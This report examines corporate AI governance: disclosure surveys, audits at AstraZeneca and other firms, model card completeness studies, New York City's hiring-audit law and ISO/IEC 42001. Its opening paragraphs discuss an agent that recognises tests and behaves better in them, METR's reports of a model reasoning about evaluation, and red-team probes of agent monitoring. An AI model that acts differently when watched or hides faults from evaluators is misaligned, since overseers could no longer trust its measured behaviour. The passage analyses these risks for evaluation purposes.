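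A model may also recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose an agent breaks its user's rules in 2% of real tasks, and the company will not release a model with a rate above 1%. The agent recognises 80% of the test tasks as tests and follows the rules in all of those. In 1,000 test tasks, it will break the rules about four times instead of 20, so its measured rate is 0.4% and it passes. Running 10,000 tasks would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be about 0.4% rather than 2%.

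METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reasoned about being in an evaluation. The model's obvious misbehaviour still somewhat reassured METR, because a company that notices such faults would probably also notice worse ones. METR would worry more if a later model seemed much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A low deception score for GPT-6.2 Astra could therefore mean either that OpenAI had fixed the fault in GPT-6.1 or that the new model hid it better.

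Evidence from real use can help distinguish these explanations. OpenAI monitors its agents inside the company and had shared incidents from this monitoring with METR. In March, a METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's agent monitoring systems. In October, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. This work requires access to the company's internal systems, so an evaluator who only gets a model a week before release could not do it.

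## Other companies: surveys, field studies and checks of published documents

Microsoft, IBM and the frontier developers publish a lot about how they check their AI systems, and investigators and journalists exposed much of what Earnest and Meta did. Most companies publish far less, and no outsider has examined their programmes, so these cases may not be typical.

### What 2,972 companies disclose

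The largest survey is Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026), which covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. A language model filled in a standard questionnaire for each company from its public documents, such as annual reports and privacy policies. It could enter an answer only if a document stated it explicitly. Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their own entries.

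| What the company discloses | Share of companies |
|---|---|
| An AI strategy or guidelines | 43.7% |
| Oversight of AI by the board or a committee | 40% |
| A team or other resource for AI governance | 31% |
| At least one kind of AI impact assessment | 28% |
| That it can trace a system's ethical impacts to someone responsible | 15.4% |
| Adherence to a formal AI governance framework | 13% |
| A policy that a person oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
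| Controls against bias | 9% |
| A register of its AI models | 2.7% |

(One page of the report gives 28.7% for frameworks, but the text beside it says that nearly nine in ten companies name none, which fits 13%.)

Companies are much more likely to disclose a strategy or a committee than the tools that would put the strategy into effect. The impact assessments they report are mostly about data. Of all companies, 18% report a data protection assessment, but only 7% report one on human rights. Fewer than a third of the 836 companies that report any assessment also disclose a policy on human oversight. For the rest, readers cannot tell who would step in if the assessment found a problem. Only 2% of the companies with bias controls, about five in the whole sample, mention a third-party audit for bias.

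About 60% of companies worth at least $50 billion have an AI strategy, compared with 33% of those worth less than $2 billion. Within each sector, the survey favoured companies with a high market value and many employees, so an ordinary company probably discloses less than the table suggests.

### Why disclosure is not the same as practice

These figures cover what companies disclose, but readers easily mistake them for what companies do. The report found that 72% of companies do not report any AI impact assessments, and it warns that a lack of disclosure "does not confirm inaction". Thomson Reuters, the company behind the foundation, nevertheless wrote on its website that 72% of companies "conduct no AI impact assessments".

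About 80 companies disclose a model register in their annual reports, and 31% of those are in finance, or roughly 25 of the 192 financial companies in the sample. But US supervisors have expected large banks to keep model inventories since at least 2011. Some of the 192 are insurers or foreign companies, and an inventory of credit models is not quite a register of AI models. Even so, many more than 25 probably keep something similar without mentioning it in an annual report.

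The opposite error is also possible. Earnest's policy required fair lending certifications, so a survey of documents would have counted them, although its compliance officer never received them.

Suppose 280 of 1,000 surveyed companies say that they carry out impact assessments. If a fifth of the 280 do so in name only, and 30% of the other 720 carry them out without reporting it, the true number is 224 + 216 = 440. If half of the 280 do so in name only, and 5% of the others carry them out without reporting it, the true number is 140 + 36 = 176. Researchers cannot tell from the survey which number is closer to the truth. They would need access to the companies, which they seldom get.

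### AstraZeneca's ethics-based audit

AstraZeneca, a drug company with over 76,000 employees, gave researchers such access early. It published five ethics principles for AI in November 2020 and commissioned an audit against them a year later. Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, observed the company for 12 months, sat in on meetings with the auditors and interviewed 18 people. (AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship.)

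An outside firm carried out the audit, and AstraZeneca's internal audit function coordinated it. The auditors reviewed the company's overall arrangements and looked closely at selected projects. They did not test any AI system, so the audit could show whether a team had followed the company's process but not whether its model worked.

AstraZeneca first had to decide what counted as AI. Internal auditors feared that a narrow definition would miss risks, while some managers and statisticians feared new paperwork for methods they had used for years. One manager insisted that the team had no AI projects, only large-scale analytics. The company settled this with examples instead of a definition. The rules don't cover a statistical test that a researcher runs during data analysis, but they do cover an automated test that helps assign patients to groups in a clinical trial.

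This was a practical answer, but it left AstraZeneca without a full inventory of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business to choose which projects they examined in depth. A department with a troubled project could have put forward a better one, and the auditors would have had no list to check against.

Parts of the company also understood risk differently, with research staff thinking of harm to patients and sales staff of money and contracts. AstraZeneca took more than six months to write its principles and another year to spread them through the business. Some employees had still not heard of the compliance document when the auditors arrived. *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), a companion article, says the outside review gave the company valuable feedback, though its authors include AstraZeneca staff who coordinated the work.

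### A group with more than 50 business units

A more recent study, *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), found similar problems in an even more loosely organised company, a multinational with more than 50 business units in industries such as retail and hospitality. The study does not name the company, but it is probably the luxury goods group LVMH, where five of the nine authors work. The other four are at Stanford University.

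The assessment ran from June 2024 to May 2025. The company selected algorithms that it used often or considered high-risk, including ones that recommend products, forecast sales and choose which customers see an advertisement. The researchers sent questions to the people responsible, interviewed them, and compared their answers with internal documents. They asked for a model card for every major system. They had no access to code or data and did not measure accuracy or fairness, so their findings describe only how people worked.

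The group's charter set out principles such as fairness, privacy and explainability. It applied to every unit but was largely advisory in practice. Each unit interpreted it for itself, and the charter's influence depended on personal relationships and on whether the unit had an enthusiast to promote it. The central team was still developing a way to check compliance.

Staff had tools for measuring fairness but often did not know when to use them. Some units included fairness in their tests, while others measured only performance. Suppose two brands in the group use the same algorithm to choose which customers to invite to a private sale. One brand checks whether the algorithm overlooks older customers, and the other checks only how much the invited customers spend. The researchers found that units often dealt with incidents internally and did not pass on the lessons, so if the first brand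 found a problem, the second might never hear of it. Staff also often had no single route for reporting a high-risk project.

Jafari Meimandi and colleagues recommend that the centre set a few minimum requirements for every unit, such as documenting each model, and supply templates, training and tools. The units would stay responsible for their own reviews and monitoring. Microsoft divides the work similarly, except that its vice presidents answer for their groups' compliance. The researchers have not tested whether their version works, and it probably will not if the minimum requirements are as easy to ignore as the charter was.

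People also spoke more openly when the researchers presented the assessment as a learning exercise rather than an audit. This helps uncover problems, but it gives a company less to show a regulator, who will want to know whether anyone broke a rule.

### A workshop at an AI start-up

Small companies have fewer units to coordinate, but often only one person with time for AI governance. *Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a start-up that makes AI software for training and guiding industrial workers and has about ten people in development and related roles. Its products are not in the EU AI Act's high-risk class, but its leaders wanted to prepare in case later ones were. Jarvers was the company's AI governance officer, which gave the researchers unusual access but also gave Jarvers a professional interest in the experiment succeeding.

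The researchers condensed the parts of the Act most relevant to developers into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight employees (three AI engineers, four other developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes on them. In small groups, they wrote down what the company already did about each requirement and suggested what it could do next. Then they placed every suggestion on a chart of impact against effort. The researchers surveyed the participants before and after, and followed the work for eight weeks.

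The staff's reactions fell into three patterns:

- Some requirements matched what developers already wanted. They had been planning better logs to trace errors that customers reported, and the same logs would help to meet the Act's logging rule.
- Others described things the company already did. An audit confirmed that the product's existing design already told users they were dealing with AI, so the company only had to document it.
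- The rest seemed to be paperwork. Developers rated technical documentation, data governance and formal risk management as high in effort and low in impact, and considered the benefit of documentation beyond compliance "negligible".

Staff generally took requirements seriously if they thought these helped users or themselves, and tended to see those that helped auditors as box-ticking. Legal uncertainty made this worse, because the simplified documentation template that the Act promises small companies was not yet available.

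The developers were probably right that documentation did little for them, since they already knew how their system worked. It mainly helps people who did not build the system, such as a bank's validator, a customer's reviewer or whoever inherits it when the developers leave. A company therefore cannot rely on developers' enthusiasm to get documentation written, and has to allow time for the work and have someone check the result.

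Two participants said afterwards that they could see how governance might improve the product. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey came from a colleague who had run the workshop. Seven of the eight still agreed that governance competed with product improvements for time and resources. The company turned the suggestions into a 12-month plan and put the tasks in the same system as its other development work, so people can at least see when someone postpones them.

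### Which parts of model cards developers leave empty

Many model cards are public, so researchers can check them without access to a company. Most studies use Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed the 32,111 cards on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half of the models had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section in 74.3% of cards, but the limitations section in only 17.4% and the evaluation section in only 15.4%. The evaluation sections tended to give one overall result instead of separate results for different groups.

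A Hugging Face employee wrote model cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking an average of 40 minutes each. Lack of time is therefore a poor excuse for an empty card, although the employee was writing up existing information and did not have to run new tests.

Later studies used other samples and methods. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) reports a manual inspection of cards. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined 100 cards and recorded whether each card covered each topic in detail, mentioned it in passing or omitted it. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) used software to extract information about 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. *Learning From the Best* (2026) includes a keyword check of 18 popular cards.

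| Study | Sample | Content | Share that had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | 32,111 cards | Limitations | 17.4% |
| Liang and colleagues | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models | Limitations | 39% |
| *Model Hubs and Beyond* | Cards inspected by hand | Bias, risks and limitations | 4% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards | Bias and fairness, including passing mentions | About 60% |
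| Erfan and colleagues | 97,940 models | Technical limitations | 16.7% |
| *Learning From the Best* | 18 popular cards | Any of intended use, limitations, risks or misuse | 67% |

The shares run from 4% to 67% because the studies chose different models and counted different things. A keyword search for any of four topics will find a match more often than a search for one, and popular models have better cards. The table therefore cannot show whether documentation has improved since 2022. But in these studies, developers describe how they built a model more often than what is wrong with it. For example, over 90% of the cards that Mamirov and colleagues examined covered the model's architecture.

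Automatic checks have their own faults. Erfan and colleagues found a description for nearly every model, but only 211 of the descriptions contained more than placeholder text. A check for whether the field was filled in would have passed almost all of them. Their software also found no statement of intended use for any of the 97,940 models. The software almost certainly missed them, because other researchers have found such statements on the same site. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool may have affected which fields appeared.

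Many of these models come from hobbyists and academics, who have less reason than a company to write a careful card. *Model Hubs and Beyond* found only a weak link between how complete a model's card was and how well the model performed.

### Scoring the large developers

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores major AI developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in the December 2025 edition, partly because the researchers had changed the questions. IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and the image generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

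Yet when Mamirov and colleagues scored 50 models in the same month, xAI was among the best, at about 80%, along with Microsoft and Anthropic. Their method has three language models judge whether public documents cover each topic, and it gives 45% of the marks to safety tests and severe risks. The index also covers in detail topics such as training data, computing power and how people use the model after release. A developer can write at length about the attacks it tested and say almost nothing about where its data came from. A customer who reads that a supplier is "transparent" should therefore ask which topics the supplier discloses information about.

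### New York City's law on hiring tools

Model cards are mostly voluntary, so a law requiring publication might close their gaps. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced such a requirement for bias audits of software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Before using such a tool, an employer must have had an independent auditor test it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates adverse impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

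Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit results from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13, fewer than 5% in each case. This doesn't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the rules cover only tools that substantially assist or replace a person's judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An outsider looking at the website can't tell whether an employer that publishes nothing has no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the rules, or is ignoring them.

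The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may keep using a tool with a low ratio if it publishes the figure. Having to publish gives employers a reason to interpret the rules narrowly, because a published ratio of 0.60 could help a rejected candidate sue under other discrimination laws.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city's consumer and worker protection department had enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. The department had relied mainly on complaints, but a candidate who never received a notice is unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

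A public register of the tools that employers use, including those they consider exempt, would make the law easier to enforce. AstraZeneca's auditors needed an inventory for the same reason.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate attests

A company that wants outside proof of its programme can seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covers its management system and not its individual models. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos compare the standard to ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which does not specify what a particular product must do.

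Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both test every model for bias before release. The first requires an adverse impact ratio of at least 0.80, and the second requires at least 0.90. A model with a ratio of 0.85 would pass at the first company and fail at the second, but both companies could hold the certificate, because both have a process and follow it. The certificate still gives a buyer evidence that the supplier assigns responsibility for AI risks and carries out internal audits, which many companies may not do. But the buyer also needs the test results for the model it plans to use.

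Certification doesn't guarantee that employees know the process, either. The start-up in the workshop study already held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but before the workshop its AI governance existed mainly in the governance officer's head and in documents that others rarely used. One follow-up task was to tell the development team about the company's certified approach to risk management.

Workday holds the certificate but faces a discrimination lawsuit over its personnel software, which many large employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in a federal court in California in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software without success, and alleges that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says that its customers make the hiring decisions.

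In July 2024 the court allowed much of the case to continue, on the theory that Workday may have acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the tools discriminate. Workday announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in 2025, while it was defending the case.

The certifier examined how Workday manages its AI, but the court has to consider what happened to particular applicants. Evidence of careful management would not by itself defeat a disparate impact claim. The parties need data on who applied, what the software recommended and whom the employers rejected. Even a bias audit under New York's law would not settle the age claim, because that law requires ratios only for sex and for race or ethnicity.
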